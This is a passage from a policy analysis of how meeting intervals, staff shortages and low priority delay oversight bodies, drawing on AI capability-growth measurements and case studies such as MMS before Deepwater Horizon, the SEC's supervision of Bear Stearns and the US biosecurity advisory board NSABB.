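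OpenAI's figures only partly support Naam. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. Assuming researchers gave them similar kinds of task in both months, the length of task they could complete at that modest level of reliability more than doubled in about seven months. Growth at 80 per cent reliability can be slower, as Naam says, and a regulator worried about dependable automation should probably use a longer doubling time than one worried about an attacker who can try many times.

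### Task length and danger

Time horizons, like Marchant's growth curves, measure performance, not danger. Most of the tasks are well specified, and METR thinks they resemble work for a new contractor more than for an experienced employee. AISI used small, self-contained hacking problems and capped the computing power each model could use, which understates what the models can do. AISI also says the results do not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

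A later test partly answered that question. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with realistic protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The simulation had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a capability that grows smoothly when measured by task length went from complete failure to complete success on this network between one model and the next. Growth of 1.2 times could therefore be enough for a system to pass a test like this, while growth of 9.5 times might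 not be. The factors in the table are best read as a measure of how old the committee's evidence will be when somebody acts on it.

Zero Energy also shows that allowing a month for analysis can be optimistic. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and that models solved it the first time it was used. If staff have to build a test like this after a hazard appears, their delay is at least five months, and the capability grows by a factor of about 2.4 in that time at d = 4. They can avoid most of this delay by building tests in advance, though they then have to guess which hazards will matter. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, even with a suitable test ready.

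The growth may not stay exponential, either. AISI calls its curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but notes that a curve that later levels off looks much the same early on. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau (for example, for lack of data or energy), continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

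There is some evidence that AI progress is accelerating. METR spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much".

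With a long delay, any of these changes could happen before the committee's advice takes effect. The capability would grow about 29-fold if the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through the 13 months, but only about threefold if growth stopped at that point.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Critics often blame American law for the slow pace of advisory committees. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees that advise the executive branch and have members from outside the federal government. A committee may not meet until its agency has filed a charter, which must state the committee's purpose, estimated yearly cost, and expected number and frequency of meetings. Most charters lapse after two years unless the agency renews them. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents.

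A federal official must call or approve each meeting and approve its agenda. The agency normally has to announce the meeting at least fifteen days ahead in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. It must also let the public attend unless a legal exemption applies, such as when members will discuss classified material.

Agencies must also clear the members. People appointed for their own expertise usually count as special government employees, so they disclose their finances and officials check them for conflicts of interest. Members who represent a group, such as an industry or a trade union, do not go through this check. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some agencies were avoiding the check by appointing people as representatives when they wanted their expert judgement. It recommended clearer guidance on such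 appointments and better information about candidates' points of view. Agencies probably used these appointments partly because clearance takes time and puts candidates off.

These rules are especially important for a committee on a dangerous technology. Many of the people who understand the technology work for the companies that sell it or hold shares in them. Without balance and disclosure, an industry could write the advice on its own regulation. Open meetings let outsiders see who argued for what, and the two-year limit makes an agency decide whether a committee is still worth having. Congress passed the Act partly because it believed there were too many committees and that private interests had too much influence in some of them.

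The rules have little effect on T. A committee that must give fifteen days' notice can still meet monthly, although the requirement makes an emergency meeting harder to call. The agency chooses how often the committee will meet when it writes the charter. Openness requirements are more likely to increase k. A subcommittee can usually work in private, but the full committee is supposed to deliberate on its advice in public, so a proposal from one meeting often waits for the next. Charters and clearances mostly delay the start. If a hazard appears before a suitable committee exists, the time it takes to charter the committee and appoint its members adds to the delay given by the formula.

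The long intervals between meetings are probably due more to lack of money and members' other jobs than to the Act. The Uranium Committee met rarely 33 years before the Act existed. Even today the Act would not apply to such a committee, because its three original members were all government officials.

In 2011 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, concluded that some of the Act's requirements discouraged agencies from using committees. Its recommendations included letting committees meet in writing, on a public web forum that could stay open for days or weeks. Members could then discuss a new paper when it arrived, which would remove most of the wait for the next meeting, and the public could still follow the discussion.

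### Interim updates to a yearly report

The *International AI Safety Report* had a similar problem, though no American statute governs it. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Planning and review took up much of the year between them. The planning phase ran from February to July 2025. Specialists then reviewed the draft, followed by the national nominees, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. With a yearly report, a finding that arrives at a random time waits about six months on average for the next edition, even if the writers can add it on the last day.

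Bengio's team judged that the field was moving too fast for one publication a year, so it published two shorter "Key Updates" between the editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The two updates cut the average wait for a finding about capabilities from about six months to about three and a half. Three publications spread evenly over the year would have cut it to about two months, but the updates came six weeks apart, after more than eight months without one, so a discovery made in February 2025 still had to wait until October. Each update also covered only part of the subject.

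A shorter, narrower document is also quicker to write and review, so the updates probably reduced L as well as T. They could not reduce the time governments take to act, because the report makes no policy recommendations and each government has to decide what to do with the findings through its own committees and legislatures.

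## How shortages of money and staff leave hazards unexamined

The formula for meeting intervals assumed that the secretariat writes up a hazard on the day it appears. A small staff usually can't, because it is still working on earlier cases. Hazards therefore wait for staff as well as for a meeting, and the wait for staff can grow much faster than the workload.

### A queue for reviews

Suppose cases reach an office at an average rate of λ a year, and its staff can complete μ a year if they always have a case to work on. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

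W = 1/(μ − λ)

The table is for a team that can complete ten reviews a year, each taking about five weeks of work on average. It gives W for different numbers of arrivals and shows how much a capability that doubles every four months would grow over that time.

| Cases arriving a year | Share of time the team is busy | Mean time to completion | Growth if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 per cent | 2.4 months | 1.5 times |
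| 8 | 80 per cent | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 9 | 90 per cent | 12 months | 8 times |
| 9.5 | 95 per cent | 24 months | 64 times |
| 10 or more | 100 per cent | no limit | no limit |

An increase from 8 new cases to 9.5 adds 19 per cent to the workload but quadruples the time a case takes from arrival to completion. A team that is busy 80 per cent of the time can still fall behind, because cases come in clusters and some take much longer than expected. It cannot save the free hours of a quiet month for a busy one, and the less spare time it has, the longer it takes to clear each backlog.

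Small changes in staffing therefore have large effects near the limit. With 9.5 arrivals, adding a tenth to capacity cuts the mean time from 24 months to 8. With 8 arrivals, losing a tenth of capacity doubles it from 6 months to 12. Unless a body charges a fee for each review, its income does not rise with its workload, so it can approach the limit even if nobody cuts its budget.

The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, that most reviews are short and a few very long, and that one team takes cases in order from a single queue. If every review took exactly the same time, the mean would be 3.6 months with 8 arrivals and 12.6 months with 9.5, so the assumption about review times changes the answer by up to a factor of about two. Real hazards may also arrive together, for example when one accident raises doubts about many similar plants, which makes the waits longer.

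The figures are also long-run averages, which a queue near its limit takes many years to reach. Even an overloaded body can look healthy at first. If a new team receives 12 cases a year and can complete 10, it will be only ten cases behind after five years, and a new case will take about a year.

The same arithmetic applies to tests. The British AI Security Institute spent five months building its Zero Energy network. A single team working at that pace could build 2.4 such tests a year. If two new models a year each needed one, each test would take an average of two and a half years to complete, including the wait for earlier tests to be finished.

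### Ways of avoiding a backlog

Officials rarely let a queue grow for ever. They usually review fewer cases, or do less work on each.

Agencies short of money and staff sometimes examine only a sample of the firms they oversee. In 2008 a division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, was tracking 146 securities firms that belonged to larger groups. The division studied in depth the filings of only the six it considered most significant, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). Nearly a third of the firms required to file had not done so. Concentrating on the largest firms is sensible if they are also the most dangerous, but it gives the others little reason to expect scrutiny. Choosing some firms at random would at least leave all of them unsure whether they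 would be examined.

An oversight body that is short of staff may rely on safety tests done by the company it oversees. Inspectors of American offshore oil platforms spent much of their time on site reading operators' records of their own safety tests, up to 34 reports in one visit, according to the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010). This is a reasonable use of time, since an operator can test its equipment far more often than an inspector can visit. But the records reveal a hazard only if the operator chose to test for it and recorded the result accurately.

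Overloaded staff also put off work that has no deadline, such as training, writing new rules and studying hazards that have not yet caused an accident. This work is easy to postpone because nobody presses for it, as a company would for a permit. Postponing it is probably the most harmful cutback for a body that oversees a changing technology, because this is the work that would reveal new kinds of danger.

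All of these practices keep an oversight body's official backlog short. Backlog length is therefore a poor measure of how overloaded the body is, and some hazards never enter the backlog.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Ten days later the Interior Secretary appointed three senior officials to an Oversight Board, which drew on interviews with more than 140 MMS employees.

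The Board found that the Gulf had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities, or one for every 54. On the Pacific coast, 5 inspectors covered 23 facilities. The law required a scheduled inspection of every facility each year, which comes to about one a week for each Gulf inspector. The same inspectors were also supposed to make unannounced visits, inspect drilling rigs once a month, investigate accidents and carry out inspections for three other federal bodies, which did not pay for this work.

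The Board also quoted a management consultant's 2007 report to the agency, which found that offshore oil production had risen by 185 per cent since 1982 while staffing had fallen by 36 per cent since 1983. Production per employee had therefore risen to about four and a half times its early-1980s level. This probably overstates the growth in workload, since one large deepwater platform can produce as much as many small ones, but the newer facilities were also more complex and further from shore.

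The permit offices show more directly how overload affects the quality of a review. Applications to modify permits in the New Orleans district rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, an increase of 71 per cent, and staffing did not keep up. In the queue model, that increase takes a team from being busy 55 per cent of the time to 94 per cent, and cases take more than seven times as long. The Board described engineers who were under heavy pressure to answer companies quickly and had trouble analysing each request adequately, but it did not report delays like those in the model. Some operators telephoned one district office after another until an engineer approved their request.

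According to a case study by the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021) at the University of Vermont, the offshore programme had about 900 people, two-thirds of them working on the Gulf. Only a fifth of the Gulf staff, or about 120 people, worked in the district offices, where the inspectors were based, so some of the shortage may have come from how managers distributed staff. One speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing said that the agency also had trouble attracting qualified engineers and inspectors and had left oil companies "on the honor system". The Board found that the highest grade for an ordinary inspector was modest and that inspectors got no extra pay for hazardous conditions.

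After the BP spill, the administration asked Congress for another $100 million for the agency's successor, whose director hoped to add 200 inspectors to the 60 in the Gulf and the Pacific, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). That would have more than quadrupled the force.

More inspectors might not have prevented the disaster. Before the blowout, the rig's crew misread a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether it leaks. The National Commission's report on the spill (2011) found that no regulation required this test or specified how to perform it, and that there were no detailed rules for testing the cement that seals a well. Extra inspectors would have had nothing to enforce on either point. More engineers at headquarters might have written those rules, but the commission did not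 blame the agency alone for their absence.

### The SEC's programme for investment banks

In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme to supervise the holding companies of large investment banks. A firm that joined could use an alternative method to calculate how much capital its securities business needed, and in exchange its parent company accepted supervision of the whole group. The Federal Reserve already supervised two of the seven groups that joined, so the SEC directly supervised the other five: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

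None of the five lasted as an independent investment bank. Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008 and sold itself to JP Morgan with the Federal Reserve's support. By late September, Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had approval to become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve.

The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the agency had taken several shortcuts of the kind an overstretched office might take. The SEC admitted Bear Stearns to its supervision program before it had finished inspecting the firm. It let firms in the program use internal auditors to check their risk-management systems, although its own rule required external auditors. Another SEC division was late in reviewing Bear Stearns' most recent annual filing.

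But the programme covered only five firms, though each was enormous, and the most serious findings concern problems that the SEC's staff had already noticed. They knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers were persistently short of staff and sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages. They did not make the firm reduce its borrowing or its mortgage holdings. Bear Stearns also met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements and still collapsed, so checking it against them faster would have found nothing wrong.

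The Inspector General did not try to determine what caused the collapse and found no evidence that any of these failings contributed to it. In the SEC statement ending the programme, chairman Christopher Cox blamed its design, saying that banks could withdraw whenever they liked, which weakened its authority. This explanation was convenient for Cox, who had not been chairman in 2004, but it fits the audit better than a shortage of staff does, because supervisors who fear that a firm will leave have a reason not to press it.

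### The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Its only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, a Geneva secretariat that member states founded in 2006 with three people. A 2022 conference raised this to four, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil-society group that reports on the treaty's meetings. Member states pay for these posts and must renew the unit's mandate at each review conference, about every five years.

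The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five of the unit's officers and an intern as serving the December 2025 meeting. Voluntary contributions may pay for some of them. These contributions can be large for such a small office. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reports that the European Union has contributed more than €14 million since 2006, but most of it went to building capacity in developing countries. That work is useful but does little to help the unit examine new hazards.

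A handful of people organise the Biological Weapons Convention's meetings, which 119 national delegations attend. They also run a database of offers and requests for assistance and help states report on their own biological activities. The treaty has no permanent arrangement for reviewing new science. In 2022 its members decided to develop one and asked a working group to propose how, along with measures on verification and other subjects. In August 2026 the group's chairman warned that new capabilities, such as the use of AI to design viruses, might outpace governments' ability to prevent their misuse.

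The working group's plans would add considerably to the unit's workload. Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the unit would set up a training programme for states that need help with their reports, improve the electronic reporting system, run an assistance network and gather views from scientific experts. It would gather those views "within existing mandates and available resources", and several of the other tasks would depend partly or wholly on voluntary contributions. In 2024, CBW Events, a news service on the treaty talks, reported that provisional cost estimates for the science and assistance mechanisms left out extra staff for the unit. Unless the members also pay for more staff, the rate at which work arrives (λ) would rise much faster than the rate at which the unit can complete it (μ).

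The proposals have moved slowly. The group spent 50 working days on substantive matters between 2023 and the start of its August 2026 session. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that, by the support unit's count, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text when the session ended on 21 August. They had five working days left, on 7–11 December. They were further from a deal than the percentage suggests, because agreement on single paragraphs binds nobody until everyone accepts the whole report. An Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that the process could implode without a deal.

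Staffing explains little of this, because the group works by consensus and any state can block it. In December 2025 the annual meeting of members could not agree on its own programme of work or rules of procedure, and ended on the first of its three scheduled days. A larger secretariat could prepare better papers, but it could not make governments agree on them. It could also follow the science while they argued, which a staff of four or five can hardly do alongside so many other duties.

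### Evidence from randomly assigned inspections

These histories cannot show how much capacity matters by itself, because each body was weak in several ways at once. Simply comparing inspected and uninspected companies does not help much either. Agencies tend to inspect workplaces after an accident or a complaint, so the inspected ones are more dangerous to begin with. They may also improve without any inspection, since a better year usually follows an unusually bad one. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even studies that try to match similar workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

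California's workplace-safety agency chose some workplaces at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's review, the study examined changes over time in both groups, so lasting differences between workplaces should not distort the result.

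Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. With 818 workplaces, they could have missed small effects but would probably have detected a large loss of jobs.

The experiment measured the value of an inspection, not of a bigger budget, but the two are fairly directly connected, since workers lose the benefit when an agency cancels a visit for lack of staff. The result is harder to apply to rare disasters. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, but an event as rare as a blowout would probably not have occurred in either group. The inspectors also knew what to look for and could penalise what they found, so the study provides little evidence about advisory bodies or unfamiliar technologies.

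### Evidence from bank supervision

Research on banks comes closer to measuring capacity itself. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, studied the hours Federal Reserve supervisors spent on different banks. They modeled supervisors as dividing a limited number of hours among banks to reduce risk. They then used the hours worked and the banks' outcomes to estimate how much supervision lowers risk, how much weight supervisors give to each kind of bank, and how valuable an additional hour would have been.

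*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* found that supervision had a significant effect on bank risk, and that a bank twice the size of another did not need twice the hours of supervision. The estimated value of an extra hour rose around the 2008 financial crisis, when supervisors were short of time. Changing the limit on hours in the paper's model changed the outcomes considerably.

Eisenbach (2016) explains on the New York Federal Reserve's blog that when staff are short and distressed banks need more attention, supervisors take the hours from small banks and not from large ones. After 2008, supervisors moved still more of their time to large banks, which left small banks less closely watched. According to Eisenbach and his co-authors, this raised risk on average across all banks. The decision may still have been right, since the failure of one very large bank can do more damage than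 the failure of many small ones.

These results are less secure than those of the inspection experiment because the supervision hours were not assigned at random. They depend on the model's assumptions about what supervisors were trying to achieve, and they could be distorted if supervisors spent more time on a bank for reasons the model leaves out. Still, both studies found that supervision reduces harm, even though their industries and methods were very different.

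### Whether money helps a captured or badly led body

Critics object that money is wasted on a body that is badly led or captured by the industry it is supposed to regulate. MMS supports their argument. Safety and Health Magazine's *Blame to go around* quotes the National Commission's finding that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", because it also collected the revenue. Most inspectors the Oversight Board interviewed described pressure from companies not to report violations. Some thought their managers gave industry the benefit of the doubt when a company appealed, and 42 per cent of those surveyed said headquarters gave them too little direction and support.

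Some of the agency's weaknesses had little to do with money or the number of inspectors. Nine in ten inspectors who answered the survey saw a critical need for more unannounced visits, but inspectors rarely made any. Coast Guard security rules required a day's notice at some facilities, and a 2007 directive from the agency's Gulf office increased the notice for all the others from 5 minutes to at least 20.

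A shortage of staff and training can bring a regulator closer to industry. Because the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had no formal training programme, it tended to recruit people who had worked for oil companies. Some inspectors relied on company employees to explain new equipment to them. In 2009 inspectors worked alone on 41 per cent of inspections, and most inspectors said that working in pairs would make it harder for an operator to talk them out of reporting a violation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the federal mine-safety agency rotate inspectors between sites to keep them independent, which is easier with more staff. Spending on training and second inspectors would therefore have reduced some of the industry's influence over MMS inspectors as well as their workload.

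The objection is right about money that comes without other changes, because an additional inspector is of little use if managers withdraw the violations she reports. After the spill, the government therefore separated safety regulation from leasing and revenue collection as well as asking for more inspectors. If a government can afford only one reform, it should first look at what the oversight body did with the warnings it already had. The SEC's staff had plenty of warnings about Bear Stearns and did not act on them, so more analysts would probably have produced more unused warnings. The permit engineers in New Orleans, however, often lacked the time to look for warnings, and more colleagues would have given them that time.

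## How low priority leads to vacancies, lapses and abolition

Extra staff do little for an oversight body if nobody calls its meetings. The officials above a weak body can also stop its work without cutting its budget, by leaving seats empty or dismissing members. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that could make dangerous microbes more harmful, has had nearly all of these problems since its founding in 2004.

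### How low standing works

The chair of such a body usually has another job. Briggs ran a national laboratory while he chaired the Uranium Committee. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists Rachel Levinson, who works for Arizona State University, as chair. An outside post makes a chair more independent of the host department but leaves little time to press officials for a meeting or an answer.

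The host department also has its own mission. The biosecurity board belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mainly funds biomedical research, including some of the experiments the board might advise against. Under the board's charter, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting and approves its agenda. NIH expected to spend 0.2 of a staff-year supporting the board, or about one day a week of one person's time.

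Officials risk little by leaving a board idle. Calling a meeting may bring an unwelcome recommendation that embarrasses them, while any harm from not calling one will probably come years later, when nobody can trace it to the missed meeting. Since nobody outside presses for a meeting either, even a conscientious official who is busy will tend to put the board last.

Vacancies build up in the same way. The health secretary appoints the board's voting members, and the charter sets no deadline for filling a seat. NIH's roster lists 5 voting members out of a possible 25, and 11 non-voting officials from federal departments. The charter suggests 21 fields of expertise for members, from virology to export controls, which five people can hardly cover. A quorum is a majority of the members actually appointed, so three are enough for the board to vote. This rule lets the board keep working with most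 of its seats empty, but it also removes one reason to fill them.

A government can often dismiss its advisers when it likes, even if they have fixed terms. The 22 members of the National Science Board, which advises and oversees a major funder of basic research, had staggered six-year terms so that they would not all leave at once. On 24 April 2026 each received an email ending their appointment immediately, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The threat of dismissal might also make advisers more cautious, but this probably matters less than the loss of experience and time, because people with other careers have little to lose.

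### The founding of the biosecurity board

The idea for NSABB came from a committee of scientists led by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, the committee met between April 2002 and January 2003 to consider how to reduce the threat of biological attack without hindering research. It studied *dual-use research*, which is legitimate scientific work that someone could misuse to do harm.

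The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2004) announced the board on 4 March 2004 as the first step in a government-wide effort. Miller reported months later in *Biosecurity a no-show* that the board had no members and that its professional staff were not yet in place. According to Relias Media's *Advisory board tackles life sciences issues*, the secretary appointed 24 members on 29 June 2005, and they met the next day. This first meeting came 483 days after the announcement, so the start-up alone took longer than the 13-month delay calculated earlier for a committee that meets every six months.

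In June 2007 the board proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research, in which scientists and their institutions would identify worrying projects and manage the risks. The government had still not adopted a policy in 2011, when papers on two such projects reached scientific journals.

### The reversal on the H5N1 papers

Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from person to person. The government asked the biosecurity board to review the teams' papers, and on 20 December 2011 it announced the board's advice that the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed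 to repeat the experiments.

The board had no power to enforce its advice. The journals held the papers back voluntarily while governments and scientists argued about them. On 30 March 2012, after reading revised versions and hearing from the researchers, the board reversed its advice. Members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published the first in May and *Science* the second in June.

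New information explains at least part of the reversal. The revised papers made it clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air, and nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. But Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, a board member who opposed publication, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the reversal. His complaint does not prove that they did, but the arrangement had a weakness because the agency that had paid for the research also controlled the agenda of the board reviewing it.

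The government issued its first dual-use policy on 29 March 2012, the day before the vote. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including H5N1. If the government had adopted such a policy soon after the board's 2007 proposal, officials might have examined the ferret experiments before they began, when changing them would have been much easier.

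### The long gap and the dismissals of 2014

The board next met in November 2012 and then did not meet again for 694 days, although its charter called for two meetings a year. Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today’s Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014) argued that the government had effectively sidelined the board after the H5N1 dispute.

On a Sunday night in July 2014, NIH emailed the biosecurity board's 11 remaining original members, out of 23, that it had approved their replacements. NIH wrote that this "may come as welcome news!", according to the Reuters journalists Begley and Morgan. CIDRAP's *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* reports that some of the 11 found the timing strange because government laboratories had just had safety lapses involving anthrax, H5N1 and smallpox. Osterholm, one of the 11, directs CIDRAP, a research centre.

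NIH said the board had not met because it was not needed. The board's head told CIDRAP it had not met because the government had been slow to write a policy for universities and other research institutions. This is plausible, since that policy appeared only in September 2014. If so, the board was waiting for the government to finish a policy the board had proposed seven years earlier.

NIH's explanation is harder to accept. Osterholm told Reuters (2014) that some members had wanted to discuss how to weigh the benefits of risky influenza experiments against the danger of an escape, but that NIH had scheduled three telephone meetings and cancelled each at the last minute. NIH did not comment on the cancellations. The subject was clearly still open, because on 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding certain *gain-of-function* experiments on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS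 and MERS. Such experiments give a microbe new or stronger abilities. The board met again five days later, so officials had imposed the most important restriction so far while their biosecurity advisers were inactive.

### How often the board met

NIH's list of meetings shows a longer gap than the one in 2012–14, with 987 days between the meetings of May 2017 and January 2020. The next meeting was 767 days later, in February 2022, so none was listed during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The list is incomplete, since it omits the closed H5N1 session of March 2012, and smaller working groups may have met in the gaps.

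The board's listed meetings were about six months apart on average from 2005 to November 2012, 4.4 months apart between October 2014 and May 2017, and about 18 months apart from then until the last listed meeting in November 2024. The board met most often while the government had stopped funding some research and needed advice on how to restart it, so the timetable seems to have followed the government's needs more than the state of the science.

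With meetings 18 months apart, the formula for meeting delays gives a mean of 31 months, assuming that members receive papers a month ahead and need two meetings to decide, and that the government then takes three months to act. In practice, the government takes far longer than that.

### From recommendation to rule

In May 2016 the board recommended that officials review the most dangerous gain-of-function proposals before funding them. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted a review procedure and ended the funding pause on 19 December 2017. In January 2023 the board recommended wider and more unified oversight. In May 2024 the government combined its separate rules for dual-use research and for work on potential pandemic pathogens into one policy, but gave institutions a year to prepare.

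| The board's recommendation | The government's policy | In force | Months from recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of dual-use research, June 2007 | For federal agencies, March 2012 | March 2012 | 57 |
| Oversight of dual-use research, June 2007 | For research institutions, September 2014 | September 2015 | 99 |
| Review of gain-of-function proposals, May 2016 | White House guidance, January 2017 | December 2017 | 19 |
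| Wider, unified oversight, January 2023 | Combined policy, May 2024 | Due May 2025 | 27, if on schedule |

The policies did not adopt everything the board had recommended, so these times are minimums for the recommendations the government left out. The effect of the delay also depended on whether research could continue in the meantime. After 2007, scientists could continue dual-use research while the government deliberated, and the ferret experiments took place during that period. In 2016 the funding pause was already in force, so the delay mostly hurt researchers and anyone who might have benefited from their work.

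Before the 2024 policy was due to start, microbiologists, biosafety specialists and COGR, which represents research universities, complained that NIH had not supplied the details institutions needed to comply. On 5 May 2025, one day before the start date, President Trump ordered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The board's 2023 advice therefore never became a settled rule.

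The same order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and two days later NIH issued its first notice on carrying out the suspension. None of the board's recommendations had led to action nearly as quickly. Writing a lasting rule was slow even with the president's backing. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order and 321 days late.

### The biosecurity policy of July 2026

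The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and have a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily. Less certain cases, where an experiment could have such an outcome, must go to a new independent review body, which agencies were to set up within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. The body should normally make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the papers, or within 30 in urgent cases.

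Like NSABB, the new body makes recommendations, but an agency cannot fund an uncertain project until the body has reviewed it. If officials left the body idle, agencies could not fund these projects and researchers would complain. Officials therefore have a reason to convene it, a reason they never had with NSABB.

The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage, until 17 November 2026, and 180 days in another, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period and keeps suspect projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The wording of the ban may also cause delay. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear it is too vague. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question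 New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports other specialists' concern that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

The new policy does not mention NSABB. The board's latest assignment was to study the risks of computer models in biology, including AI tools that could help design a dangerous pathogen, within the scope of the 2024 policy. The new policy replaces the 2024 one and requires OSTP to convene a group of government departments to follow developments in AI and biology. The board's charter, filed in April 2024, was due to end two years later unless the department renewed it. The U.S. Code requires the secretary to establish the board, but that does not give it members, meetings or work.

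### The Office of Technology Assessment

Low priority can also end a body that has plenty of staff. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members independent analysis of technical subjects. The office had around 200 people and a budget of about $20 million a year. It produced more than 700 reports, on topics from nuclear war to genetic engineering. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties.

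After Republicans won both houses in 1994, they wanted to cut Congress's own spending before anyone else's. They withdrew funding from the Office of Technology Assessment, and it closed in September 1995. Critics argued that it duplicated the work of other agencies and the National Academies. Some conservatives also considered it biased, partly because it had doubted President Reagan's missile defence programme.

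They also complained that it was slow. A full study often took more than a year, by which time Congress might already have voted. In this case, slowness was partly a cause of the office's low standing. The office also depended on committee chairs, who requested most of its studies, and its balanced governance did not protect it when the election replaced all of them.

Congress never repealed the office's founding law, so it could restore the office by funding it. The Government Accountability Office later took on some similar work.

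### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, founded in 2022, was part of the Department of Homeland Security. Its members, government officials and private experts who all had other jobs, investigated major computer intrusions and published what they learned. They could not compel anyone to give evidence, but they still worked fairly quickly. They reviewed a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email systems in about eight months and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it.

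In December 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, an advisory committee of the US Department of Homeland Security, began an inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers who had broken into several US telephone companies and whom American officials link to the Chinese government. In January 2025, at the start of the new administration, the department's acting secretary dismissed all members of its advisory committees, before the board had finished the inquiry. The FBI and other agencies continued their own investigations, but they had no duty to publish a general account of what had gone wrong.

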